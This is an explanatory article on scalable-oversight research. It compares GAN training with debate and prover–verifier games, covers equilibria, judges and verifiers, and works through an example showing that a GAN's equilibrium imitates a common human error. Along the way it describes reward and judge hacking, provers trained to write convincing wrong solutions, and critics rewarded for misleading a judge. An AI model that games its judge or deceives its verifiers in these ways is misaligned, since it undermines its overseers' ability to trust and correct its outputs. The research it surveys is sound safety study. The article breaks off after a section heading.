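# How GAN training differs from debate and prover–verifier oversight of AI

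## How GANs, debate and prover–verifier games work

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning method in which two neural networks train against each other. The generator produces artificial samples, such as pictures of handwritten digits. The discriminator receives both real and artificial samples and learns to tell them apart. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more realistic samples for the discriminator to classify them as real.

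Researchers have since studied similar games for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided, such as writing a proof too long for anyone to read. In debate, AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, and training rewards them for winning. In a prover–verifier game, a strong, untrusted model sends messages to a weaker, trusted model, which learns when to accept them.

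GANs, debate and prover–verifier games all get their training signal from a contest, so lessons from the long experience with GANs might apply to oversight. Whether they do depends on the rules of each game.

### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police: competition improves both until the fake currency is indistinguishable from the genuine. Formally, the two networks play for a single quantity V:

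min_G max_D V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

x is a real example from the training data, z is a draw of random noise, and G(z) is the sample the generator makes from that noise. D is the discriminator's output, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that its input came from the data. E denotes an average, over real examples in the left-hand term and over draws of noise in the right-hand term. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights (the numbers inside a network that determine its behaviour) to raise V, and the generator's weights to lower it. The generator affects only the term that contains z.

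Suppose the discriminator gives a real digit a probability of 0.9 and a generated digit 0.2. With natural logarithms, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33, not far below its maximum of zero. If the generator then changes so that its digit scores 0.6, the second term becomes log 0.4 and V drops to about −1.02. The discriminator's next update raises V again.

One round of training runs as follows:

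1. The training program draws a small batch of noise, turns it into samples with the generator, and draws an equally large batch of real examples.
2. The discriminator scores both batches, and its weights take a small step along the gradient of V, the direction in which V rises fastest.
3. The program repeats these two steps k times in all. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the cheapest choice.
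4. The program draws fresh noise, and the generator's weights take one step in the direction that lowers V, while the discriminator's weights stay as they are.

Each round of GAN training updates the discriminator a little before the generator takes a step. This keeps the discriminator close to optimal as long as the generator changes slowly. Fully training the discriminator before each generator step would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting.

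Early in training, the generated samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. This leaves log(1 − D(G(z))) almost flat, so the generator gets hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to maximise log D(G(z)) instead. The discriminator's last step usually converts a raw score into a probability with a sigmoid. In that case, at D = 0.01, the slope with respect to the raw score has a magnitude of 0.01 for the original expression and 0.99 for the replacement. The change gives the generator a usable signal from the start and keeps the game's fixed point the same.

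The discriminator's training labels don't require human inspection. The program takes each real example from the dataset and each artificial one from the generator, so it can automatically label data 1 and generated samples 0, whatever they look like. The label records only where a sample came from, not whether it is good or true.

In ordinary training, one network adjusts its weights to reduce one cost. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, explains that each network's cost in a GAN also depends on the other network's weights, which it cannot control. This is why GAN training is called a game. Bae's *Tutorial 9* (2022), a set of university teaching slides, gives the standard definition of a zero-sum game as one in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The GAN in the form written above is zero-sum because one player tries to increase V and the other tries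 to decrease it. It is not strictly zero-sum when the generator uses the substitute objective.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds, because no other strategy does better against an opponent who plays that way. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone outside the game, and two players who keep adjusting to each other may never reach one. For an ideal GAN, the Nash equilibrium is a generator whose samples follow the same distribution as the training data and a discriminator that can only guess whether a sample is real.

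The purpose of GAN training is to produce a generator. Once trained, the generator makes each new sample from fresh noise in a single pass, without the discriminator.

### Debate

Debate addresses a problem that GANs don't have, which is that nobody may know the right label. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) considers questions that are too hard for humans to answer, and whose proposed answers are too hard for humans to assess because they can contain flaws too subtle to notice. It proposes giving a second AI system an incentive to find those flaws and point them out.

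The original debate game has two debaters, Alice and Bob. Both see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who wins, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning. Neither is assigned a side, so both may give the same answer and neither has to defend a falsehood.

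Irving and colleagues illustrated the rules with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debate follows a single line of objection and reply instead of covering every consideration for and against every destination. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. The proposal rests on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than lying successfully, and whether that is true is an empirical question.

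The natural way to train the debaters is self-play, in which one model plays both sides and learns from the games. Go programs such as AlphaZero reached superhuman strength this way, and Irving and colleagues described AlphaZero as a debate system in which the rules of Go replace the human judge. Self-play keeps the opponents evenly matched because they share the same weights, and each improvement on one side makes the other's task harder.

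Reinforcement learning uses the judge's verdicts to update the model's weights. The model produces responses, the judge assigns each a reward, and the training algorithm makes high-reward responses more probable and low-reward ones less so. Because the algorithm requires only a numerical reward, it can run where no correct answer is available, but it also reinforces whatever the judge rewards. The procedure is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the judge is an AI model, and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program instead checks the answer against a known solution.

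Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so Irving and colleagues expected a reward predictor, a model trained to imitate those verdicts, to replace the human judge in most debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the predictor could be weaker than the debaters. Experimenters can test it by comparing its verdict with a person's on the same debate.

Irving and colleagues' one experiment used an even simpler arrangement. Two players saw an image of a handwritten digit, each claimed a label for it, and they took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was an image classifier that the researchers had trained in advance to recognise digits from four or six pixels and then kept fixed. The players chose each move by searching through possible continuations of the game, using 10,000 trial runs, and did not learn.

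The debate is needed only during training. Afterwards, the system can stop after the opening answers, because a model that has learned to give answers that survive an attack can give them without one. Irving and colleagues extended this idea to systems that take actions, where each action is debated during training but the system acts without debate in use.

Recent experiments mostly use an asymmetric form, in which a proposer gives an answer, a critic comments on it, and a judge rules on that one answer instead of choosing between two. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google language model this way on competition-style mathematics problems. Alice, the proposer, writes a solution that ends in a final answer. Bob, the critic, sees the problem and the solution and writes a critique. In a longer version, Alice also writes a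 rebuttal. A smaller language model then reads the exchange, and Alice wins if it judges her final answer correct, regardless of the quality of her reasoning. Both players can reason before they write, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning.

The judge votes eight times on each exchange. If a fraction r of the votes favours Alice, she receives a reward of r and Bob receives 1 − r, so six votes out of eight give Alice 0.75 and Bob 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1 rather than 0, but the equilibria are the same as in a zero-sum game. One model plays both roles under different prompts, and each training step includes games in which it learns as Alice and games in which it learns as Bob. The judge's weights never change. The problems have known answers, but Kenton and colleagues kept this ground truth out of debate training to imitate tasks for which none exists. They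 used it only to measure the accuracy of the model and the judge.

They tried two instructions for Bob. One asked him to confirm correct solutions and criticise only material flaws, and the other asked for the strongest case against Alice. The payoff rule was the same for both. Under either instruction, Bob gets a lower payoff for honestly confirming a correct solution than for persuading the judge to reject it, and training acts on this incentive.

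In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic choose its side. After reading the proposer's answer, the critic declares that it agrees or disagrees and must keep to that position for the rest of the debate, so it acts more as a second checker than as an opponent. Other experiments have assigned each debater a side, so one may have to defend an answer it would not have endorsed. Elasky and colleagues measured how accurately a judge labels answers as right or wrong after reading a debate, since such labels could later serve as rewards, but they did not train the debaters or the judge. They mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer before the judge and no critic replies.

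### Prover–verifier games

The prover–verifier game is based on the interactive proof, an idea from 1980s theory of computation. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with far more. The verifier accepts only what it has checked, but with the right questions it can settle problems it could not solve alone. In the classical theory, a mathematician designs the verifier's procedure. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) replaced both parties with neural networks that learn the procedure by playing the game.

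This prover–verifier game uses yes-or-no questions. The prover sees an input x and sends one message z. The verifier sees as much of x and z as its limited capacity allows and gives a probability for each answer. If y is the correct answer, the verifier's loss is −log p(y | x, z), where p is the probability the verifier assigns. This loss is small when the verifier is confident and right. The prover's loss is −log p(yes | x, z), so it falls as the verifier assigns "yes" a higher probability, whether or not "yes" is correct.

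When the correct answer is "yes", the prover and verifier have identical losses and cooperate, but when it is "no", they are opponents. So the game is not zero-sum, unlike the basic GAN and debate. Anil and colleagues wanted the game to produce a verifier that is complete, meaning that some prover can convince it whenever the answer is "yes", and sound, meaning that no prover can convince it when the answer is "no".

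One of their tasks shows what a learned proof can look like. Each image is a ten-by-ten grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the verifier must determine the colour of the plus. The prover sees the whole grid, but the verifier can look at only part of it and relies on the prover's message to choose where. The players learned to communicate in coordinates without being instructed to. If the grid contains a plus of the colour the prover argues for, the prover sends its position and the verifier finds it there. If not, the prover sends the position of the most plus-like patch it can find, and the verifier checks that patch and rejects the claim.

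The order in which the players commit to their strategies matters here, but a Nash equilibrium treats them as choosing at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits first, and the other, the follower, responds as well as it can. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader has chosen the strategy that serves it best given that response. By the minimax theorem, which Bae also covers, a player in a finite two-player zero-sum game can guarantee itself the same payoff whether it goes first or second, provided the players may randomise.

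The theorem does not apply to the prover–verifier game. If the prover leads, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. An informative message would let the verifier answer "no" with confidence whenever "no" is right, which carries a heavy penalty for the prover, whereas a verifier without that information can only hedge. If the verifier leads, and fixes its strategy before it sees the particular problem, Anil and colleagues proved that the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. The proof depends on restrictive assumptions about the players' available strategies, and Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, showed that the result fails without them. The experiments also differed from the setting the theory assumes. Computing how a follower would respond to each change by the leader takes a lot of computation, so Anil and colleagues instead alternated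 gradient updates of verifier and prover, much as in a GAN, and looked for Nash equilibria.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, applied the game to language models and grade-school mathematics. Here the prover's message is a complete written solution, and the verifier judges whether its final answer is correct. A single model plays both a "helpful" prover, which should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover, which should write incorrect solutions that the verifier also accepts. The verifier is a much smaller model and is not told which role produced the solution.

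Each round of training starts with the verifier. It receives equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from the untrained prover and the provers of earlier rounds, and learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the problem's known answer. The verifier's weights then stay fixed while the prover learns by reinforcement learning. In the idealised form of the reward, a solution that fits the assigned role always gets a higher reward than one that does not, and among solutions that fit, more convincing ones get higher rewards. Kirchner and colleagues departed from this in the variant that worked best, which gave a flat penalty to any solution with a below-average verifier score.

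The prover and verifier train on separate halves of the problems, and both start each round from their original weights. Only the collection of solutions used to train the verifier carries over to the next round, and by then it includes the prover's latest deceptive solutions. Training produces two models, the verifier and a prover that can play a helpful or a sneaky role. The prover in its helpful role is the one to deploy, and the verifier can check solutions. In its sneaky role, the prover can generate subtly wrong solutions for training critics.

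A later variant, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), divides the prover's work between a solver, which finds the answer, and a translator, which presents it to the verifier. A translation counts as faithful if its answer matches the solver's. The "legibility tax" is the accuracy a prover gives up to write solutions that a weak verifier can follow.

### The games side by side

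Debate is a kind of prover–verifier game under Hammond and Adam-Day's general definition. In such a game, the verifier aims at the true label but cannot find it alone, any of the provers could find it, and the provers' interests do not fully match the verifier's. Debate has two provers and one verifier, while the game of Anil and colleagues has one of each. The practical difference is that Hammond and Adam-Day assumed the verifier trains on correctly labelled examples, whereas debate is meant for questions on which nobody has such labels. The table compares the games as Goodfellow and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, and Kirchner and colleagues trained them.

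| | GAN | Proposer–critic debate | Prover–verifier game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns | Generator and discriminator | One model in the roles of proposer and critic; the judge stays frozen | Verifier and prover; the prover is one model in a helpful and a sneaky role |
| Labels or rewards | Discriminator: real or generated, known from the sample's origin. Generator: the discriminator's output | The judge's votes; ground truth serves only for evaluation | Verifier: ground truth. Prover: the verifier's score combined with ground truth |
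| Order of play | The generator makes a sample, the discriminator scores it | Solution, critique, sometimes a rebuttal, then the verdict | The prover writes a solution, the verifier scores it |
| Order of updates | k discriminator steps, then one generator step | Both roles in the same training step | In each round the verifier first, then the prover in both roles |
| What remains in use | The generator | The model in its role as proposer, which can answer without a debate | The helpful prover, with the verifier as a checker and the sneaky prover as a source of flawed solutions |

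## Three views of what GANs teach about oversight

Few researchers have argued at length about whether experience with GANs applies to oversight, so the three views below are partly reconstructed from passing remarks and design choices, such as whether the judge's weights change during training. Some researchers hold more than one of these views.

### GAN experience carries over

Irving and colleagues cited GANs as one reason for optimism about debate. They pointed out that the best image generators of the time used competitive training, as did the strongest Go and chess programs, and they expected advances in these fields to carry over to AI alignment. Their remark on GANs is one sentence long, but the surrounding argument applies to competitive training in general. Each side's progress makes the other's task harder, so both get exercises of the right difficulty without anyone having to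 design a curriculum.

They took a similar view of the risks. They knew of no theory showing that self-play reliably converges to optimal play, but other competitive games have the same problem, so debate could use any solution found for them. Anil and colleagues likewise suspected that some advances in GAN optimisation could help train a prover and a verifier, but left the question to later work.

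A more recent experiment used GAN methods to counter reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task well. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a live melody with chords, without seeing upcoming notes. When reinforcement learning rewarded chords that fitted the melody, the model learned to repeat a few simple ones, which scored well but made dull music.

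Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learns to distinguish the model's chord sequences from those in a dataset of existing music. The model receives an extra reward of −log(1 − D(y)), where D(y) is the probability the discriminator assigns to a sequence y being from the dataset. This reward is about 0.22 when D(y) = 0.2 and about 2.30 when D(y) = 0.9. Repetitive chords earn little of it because they are easy to recognise as artificial. Realistic chords that ignore the melody still lose the original reward for fitting it.

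The experiment also limited how often the discriminator was updated, because a GAN discriminator that learns too quickly is known to leave the generator without a useful signal. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator received one update for every five updates of the model. After that, it received an update only when the model's recent average adversarial reward exceeded 1.0, which corresponds to a D(y) of about 0.63. In simulations and in a study with 12 expert musicians, the resulting model produced more varied accompaniment than models trained by reinforcement learning without a discriminator. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial methods had mostly fallen out of favour since the arrival of large language models, but argued that these methods remain valuable against reward hacking.

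Music is a favourable case for GAN training because a dataset of good accompaniment exists, and producing music that resembles it is close to the goal. Nobody has a comparable dataset of correct answers to questions that humans cannot answer.

A more literal use of the GAN design would train a deception detector alongside the model it monitors. The designers would build tasks on which a deceptive answer scores higher than an honest one. The model's reward would be its task score, minus a penalty if the detector caught a deceptive answer, and the detector would learn from the model's latest answers. The designers would know which answers were deceptive because they had built the tasks, much as a GAN program records which samples came from the generator. The detector would be useful for oversight only if it also recognised kinds of deception that the designers had not planned.

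### The judge should learn, as a discriminator does

Another view is that GANs show the risk of training an AI system against a judge that doesn't change. A generator trained against a fixed discriminator could settle on whatever samples that discriminator misjudges. GAN training prevents this by updating the discriminator on the generator's newest samples, a protection that an unchanging judge of an AI system lacks.

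*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the problem to a shift in the data. An evaluator learns from a fixed set of outputs, but as the model trains, its outputs move away from that set, and the evaluator has to score kinds of output it has never seen. The survey therefore recommends updating the evaluator alongside the model. One method it covers, APO, does this through an alternating min–max game between a reward model and a language model. This game has the same structure as a GAN and does not need new human labels at every step.

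In oversight research, prover–verifier games follow this principle most closely. Anil and colleagues read Irving and colleagues as expecting opposing debaters to make the system robust. By contrast, they wanted their own game to discover forms of proof that a verifier can rely on, which requires the verifier to learn. Kirchner and colleagues described their method as adversarial training for the verifier. When they rewarded a prover only for the verifier's score, it learned to produce convincing wrong answers, but learning to do so generally took more training in later rounds, after the verifier had learned from earlier exploits.

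*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines a GAN with ground truth. A language model, the reasoner, solves mathematics problems. A program cuts its reasoning into slices, ending each slice where a new step clearly begins or when the slice reaches 320 tokens (words or parts of words). A second language model, the discriminator, marks each slice 1 for sound or 0 for unsound. The reasoner's reward is the average of these marks, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

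The discriminator's reward has two parts. One is the GAN objective from Goodfellow and colleagues, with slices of reference solutions in place of real data. The other, with half the weight, measures how well the discriminator's marks agree with whether the final answer is correct. So the discriminator learns partly to identify where a slice came from and partly to judge whether it belongs to a successful solution.

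On problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, this training raised one model's accuracy from 54.0% to 61.3% and another's from 43.7% to 53.7%. Each gain is measured against the same model before this training, so it could come from the discriminator, the reward for correct answers, or both.

Liu and colleagues criticised earlier methods for relying on fixed critics, but they also warned that training the reasoner and discriminator together can lead to reward hacking. The discriminator may come to score steps too highly while the reasoner learns to write plausible steps with little content. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* similarly warns that an evaluator and a model that adapt only to each other can settle on shared shortcuts. A learning judge therefore needs some outside source of truth, such as the known answers used in the prover–verifier experiments.

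### Oversight rests on a fixed judge and on rules

Debate theorists look for protection in the rules of the debate. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes earlier theory as the design of protocols, which are rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the human judge should evaluate their arguments. In the protocol of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), for example, Alice divides a problem into smaller claims, Bob assigns each a probability, and Alice uses those probabilities to choose which claim to debate further. Recursive debates of this kind are meant to reach a claim small enough for a limited judge to check directly. In a GAN, by contrast, the discriminator receives a whole sample, and no such procedure directs it to the part most likely to be wrong.

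On this view, a judge that learns during the game can defeat the purpose of debate, which is meant to work without assuming that someone knows the truth while the game is running. Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed in their experiment with handwritten digits because training it together with the players would have made that assumption and been "particularly bad as a test of debate". The judge had learned from labelled digits beforehand, so it depended on ground truth, but not on the truth about the images under debate.

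Irving and colleagues also saw a difference in incentives. In their game, either debater may choose the true answer, so the rules do not require anyone to fool the judge, whereas a GAN generator succeeds only to the extent that the discriminator mistakes its samples for real data. This contrast is weaker in the proposer–critic form of the game, where the critic gets a higher reward if it persuades the judge to reject a correct answer.

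The 2026 debate-training experiments at Google DeepMind led to a newer version of this position. In a blog post about them, Kenton and colleagues accepted the premise behind training the judge. They hypothesised that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless something in the training process prevents it. To prevent this, they added a critic and left the judge unchanged. In the paper, they argued that debate is more likely than continual updating of a reward model to keep working as models become more capable, because the model being trained also assists the judge. A model that gets better at mathematics also gets better at finding mistakes, but better verdicts for retraining a judge do not appear automatically.

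The post compares the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, although the critic argues against Alice's solution, as a prosecutor would. The critic may even lie, since developers keep only Alice's opening answer. In this setup, humans design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol instead of judging outputs one by one.

In the experiments, debate reduced judge hacking, but only after the researchers limited the length of the critiques. They chose the limit by trial and error, and it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. On the theoretical side, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) concedes that the source of human judgement in its model is likely to be flawed in practice, because people make mistakes and reward models learn to imitate people's judgements from a limited number of examples. Good rules can reduce how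 much a judge has to decide, but the result still depends on the judge's final decision being right.

### Where the views are compatible

Irving and colleagues hoped to borrow methods from GANs and also insisted on a fixed judge. These positions are consistent because GAN experience may help with training two opponents so that neither falls behind, while the judge and the rules determine which of them wins. Kenton and colleagues, for instance, cut the learning rate to a quarter of its value in the single-player baseline to keep two-player training stable. GAN experience could help with adjustments like this, which don't change the judge.

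The papers also share authors. Natasha Jaques was a senior author of the music experiment and a co-author of the debate-training paper. Harri Edwards worked on both that paper and the prover–verifier games of Kirchner and colleagues. Co-authorship is weak evidence of what someone believes, but the overlap suggests these are not separate camps.

The main disagreement is over whether to update the judge, and much of it depends on whether correct answers are available as labels. Kirchner and colleagues had them for every training problem and listed this as a limitation. Kenton and colleagues observed that anyone with such labels would train on them directly, without an AI judge. That objection is fair if accuracy is the only goal, but Kirchner and colleagues also wanted solutions that people could check, and training for correctness alone made their model's solutions harder to follow.

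*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) proposes a compromise in which skilled human judges first decide many debates and an AI judge learns from their verdicts. Debaters then train against the AI judge, while people keep correcting it on new subjects and as the debaters improve. These corrections would give the judge new training data on questions without known answers. But because the data are human verdicts, an argument that regularly misleads people would mislead the AI judge too.

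### Which player corresponds to the discriminator?

Any lesson from GANs depends on which player in an oversight game corresponds to the discriminator. *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs* (2024), a survey, describes debate as a game with two or more adversarial generators and one discriminator, which makes the judge the discriminator. It also notes that researchers commonly regard both judge and critic models as discriminators. In a prover–verifier game, the verifier is the obvious candidate.

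Debate researchers tend to distinguish prover–verifier games from debate. Elasky and colleagues wrote that prover–verifier games have a single-agent setting and optimise for readable reasoning instead of true conclusions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* places the version by Anil and colleagues closer to consultancy than to debate, because no second prover contradicts the first. A lesson from GANs that applies to the verifier may therefore not apply to the debate judge, even though both give verdicts.

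The table compares the three candidates, using the debate of Kenton and colleagues and the prover–verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues.

| Property of a GAN discriminator | Judge in debate | Critic in debate | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns as its opponent learns | No | Yes | Yes, in alternating phases |
| Gives the score that trains the generator | Yes | No, but its critique affects the judge's votes | Yes, in combination with ground truth |
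| Learns from labelled examples | Not during debate training | No | Yes, from solutions labelled correct or incorrect |
| Has a goal opposed to the generator's | No, it has no payoff | Yes | Only when the prover is sneaky |
| Does better by accepting a good example | No, it has no payoff | No | Yes |

The question of whether 1,003 is prime shows what follows from each choice. It is not prime, because 17 × 59 = 1,003. Suppose a model answers that it is prime and argues that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 do not divide it. Each of these checks is correct, but the argument is incomplete because a full check has to include every prime up to 31.

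**The judge as discriminator.** If no critic replies and the judge accepts the argument in six of its eight votes, the model earns 0.75, and training makes similar arguments more likely. In a GAN, the discriminator's next update would lower the score of such a sample, but the judge's weights stay the same, so it can repeat the mistake. By this comparison, a frozen judge resembles a GAN in which only the generator is trained, which favours training the judge too.

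**The critic as discriminator.** Now Bob replies that 17 × 59 = 1,003. The judge can check one multiplication, and only one vote in eight still goes to Alice, so she earns 0.125 and Bob 0.875. Training pushes Alice to check more divisors and Bob to find the ones she missed, so they compete as a generator and discriminator do. The frozen judge now corresponds to the formula for V, which also stays the same throughout GAN training. But a judge can be wrong about whether an answer is true, while the labels in the formula are always right about where a sample came from.

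Preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues give some support to this comparison. Debate with a critic that did not learn performed no better than training without a critic, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to train together with the proposer. They reported this only briefly, and the frozen critics were separate models that may have differed in other ways too.

The comparison fails when Alice is right. If she answers that 1,003 is not prime and gives the two factors, Bob still scores higher if he persuades the judge to reject her answer. A GAN discriminator, by contrast, loses score whenever it rejects a real example, and half of its examples are real. Bob's payoff has no built-in penalty for false alarms, so he is penalised only if the judge recognises that his attack is unfounded.

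**The verifier as discriminator.** In the prover–verifier game, a program uses the known answer, "not prime", to label the incomplete argument incorrect and a solution with the two factors correct. The verifier learns to score the factorisation higher, and by later rounds its training examples have included the trick of stopping at 13. Of the three, this is the closest match to a GAN, since the verifier gives a score and learns from labelled examples that include the prover's recent attempts. It also depends most heavily on ground truth, because the program could not label either solution without the known answer.

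Even here, the labels mean something different. A GAN program would label both of the model's solutions 0, including the correct one, because the model wrote them. It would label a dataset solution 1, even if its human author had also stopped at 13.

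## The GAN equilibrium matches the data, true or false

A GAN program labels each sample by its origin, so the game rewards a generator for resembling the dataset. The formula for V determines how close the resemblance would be in an ideal game. Goodfellow and colleagues first worked out the best discriminator against a given generator, then which generator does best when each one faces the best discriminator against it.

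### From the best discriminator to the best generator

Let p_data(x) be the probability of a sample x in the data and p_g(x) the probability that the generator produces it. If there are finitely many possible samples, V is a sum with one entry for each:

V = Σ_x [p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x))]

An unrestricted discriminator can choose D(x) separately for each x, so it can maximise every entry on its own. Write a for p_data(x), b for p_g(x) and y for D(x). The entry is then a log y + b log(1 − y), and its slope, a/y − b/(1 − y), is zero at y = a/(a + b). The slope falls as y rises, so this point is the maximum. The best discriminator is therefore:

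D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

If half of the discriminator's examples are real, D*(x) is the share of real ones among all the copies of x that it receives.

Putting D* back into V leaves a quantity C that depends only on the generator:

C(G) = E_data[log (p_data / (p_data + p_g))] + E_g[log (p_g / (p_data + p_g))]

E_data is an average over real samples and E_g an average over generated ones. Let m = (p_data + p_g)/2, the midpoint of the two distributions. The first fraction equals half of p_data/m and the second equals half of p_g/m. Each half contributes −log 2, which gives:

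C(G) = −log 4 + KL(p_data ‖ m) + KL(p_g ‖ m) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_g)

KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is never negative and is zero only when p and q are the same distribution. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the mean of KL(p ‖ m) and KL(q ‖ m), where m is the average of p and q. In nats (using natural logarithms), it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2, about 0.693, for distributions that don't overlap.

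The generator cannot change the constant −log 4, about −1.386, so it can lower the objective only by reducing the divergence. The only minimum is at p_g = p_data, where D* equals 1/2 for every sample. The derivation uses only the probability of each sample, not whether the sample is true.

### An example in which most people are wrong

Suppose 80% of human answers to a question state a common error and 20% state the truth. A GAN trained on these answers starts with a generator that produces the error and the truth equally often. Among 100 real and 100 generated answers, 80 real and 50 generated ones state the error, so the optimal discriminator's output D* is 80/130, or about 0.615, on the error. On the truth it is 20/70, or about 0.286. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions is about 0.051 nats.

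The discriminator now gives the error a higher probability of being real, so the generator lowers V by stating the error more often. The table shows D* and the divergence for five possible generators.

| Generated answers that state the error | D* on the error | D* on the truth | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 0.167 | 0.423 |
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.051 |
| 60% | 0.571 | 0.333 | 0.024 |
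| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.444 | 1.000 | 0.075 |

Of the five generators, the one that always tells the truth has the highest divergence from the data, much higher than even one that always states the error.

The generator stops at 80% only if the discriminator keeps adapting. If the discriminator's outputs stayed at 0.615 and 0.286, the generator would do best by stating the error every time. When the discriminator adapts, D* on the error falls below 0.5 once the generator states the error more often than people do, which pushes the generator back toward 80%.

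D* also shows how far the generator is from the data on each answer. *Discriminator Contrastive Divergence* (2020) explains that D*/(1 − D*) equals p_data/p_g and that some methods use this ratio to filter a generator's samples. In the example, the ratio is 1.6 for the error and 0.4 for the truth. To match the data, a filter would keep every generated error and only a quarter of the true answers. Out of 100 answers from the 50/50 generator, 50 errors and about 12.5 truths would remain. Filtering with a perfect discriminator would therefore raise the share of errors from 50% to 80%, the same as in the data.

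Ordinary language-model training has a similar target, because it raises the probability of the text in the training data. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that the training objective encourages because they are likely under the training data. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant.

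The largest models were generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 answered that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. In the example above, the generator's error rate likewise rises from 50% to 80% as it learns its data better.

Lin and colleagues had dropped some draft questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which weakens the comparison. They therefore also tested the models on questions with the same wording pattern but no misconception behind them. Larger models did better on those, which supports imitation as the cause.

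The models in that experiment date from 2021 or earlier and had mostly learned by imitating text. Later systems also train on human or AI feedback. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that such training reduces common misconceptions. This fits Lin and colleagues' advice to use objectives other than imitation. Debate is one such objective, and whether its equilibria are truthful depends on the judge and the rules.

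### The ideal discriminator ends up uninformative

At the equilibrium, the discriminator gives both the error and the truth a score of 1/2, so its output no longer depends on the answer. Dai, Almahairi and colleagues (2017) explained why this has to happen in *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks*. The generator's only training signal comes from the discriminator, so if the discriminator still scored some samples above others, the generator would move towards those and away from the data distribution.

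A GAN's discriminator can end up outputting 1/2 for everything without harm, because nobody needs it once the generator is finished. An overseer, however, has to remain useful. Kirchner and colleagues, for example, meant their trained verifier to keep checking solutions. A discriminator that always outputs 1/2 gives V the same value, −log 4, whatever the generator does. If the generator later switched to stating the error every time, it would get no signal to change back.

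Real discriminators usually stop short of this ideal, and *Discriminator Contrastive Divergence* treats what they still detect as usable information about the remaining mismatch. But a similar loss of signal does occur in practice. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports that training was unstable with a critic that had to distinguish a language model's answers from expert ones. It attributes the instability partly to the critic having to guess as the two sets of answers became alike.

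Dai and colleagues showed that a different game can keep the discriminator informative. Their discriminator assigns each sample a score, and the generator is trained to keep its average score low and its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its output, high. At the optimum, the generator matches the data and the score of a sample x is −log p_data(x) plus a constant.

In the 80/20 example, leaving out the constant, the discriminator gives the error a score of 0.223 and the truth 1.609, where lower is better. The lower score draws the generator towards the error, the entropy reward draws it towards an even split, and the two balance when 80% of its answers are errors. After training, this discriminator still distinguishes the answers, but by how common each one is, so if used as an overseer it would score the error as better.

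### A discriminator of limited size can accept a poor match

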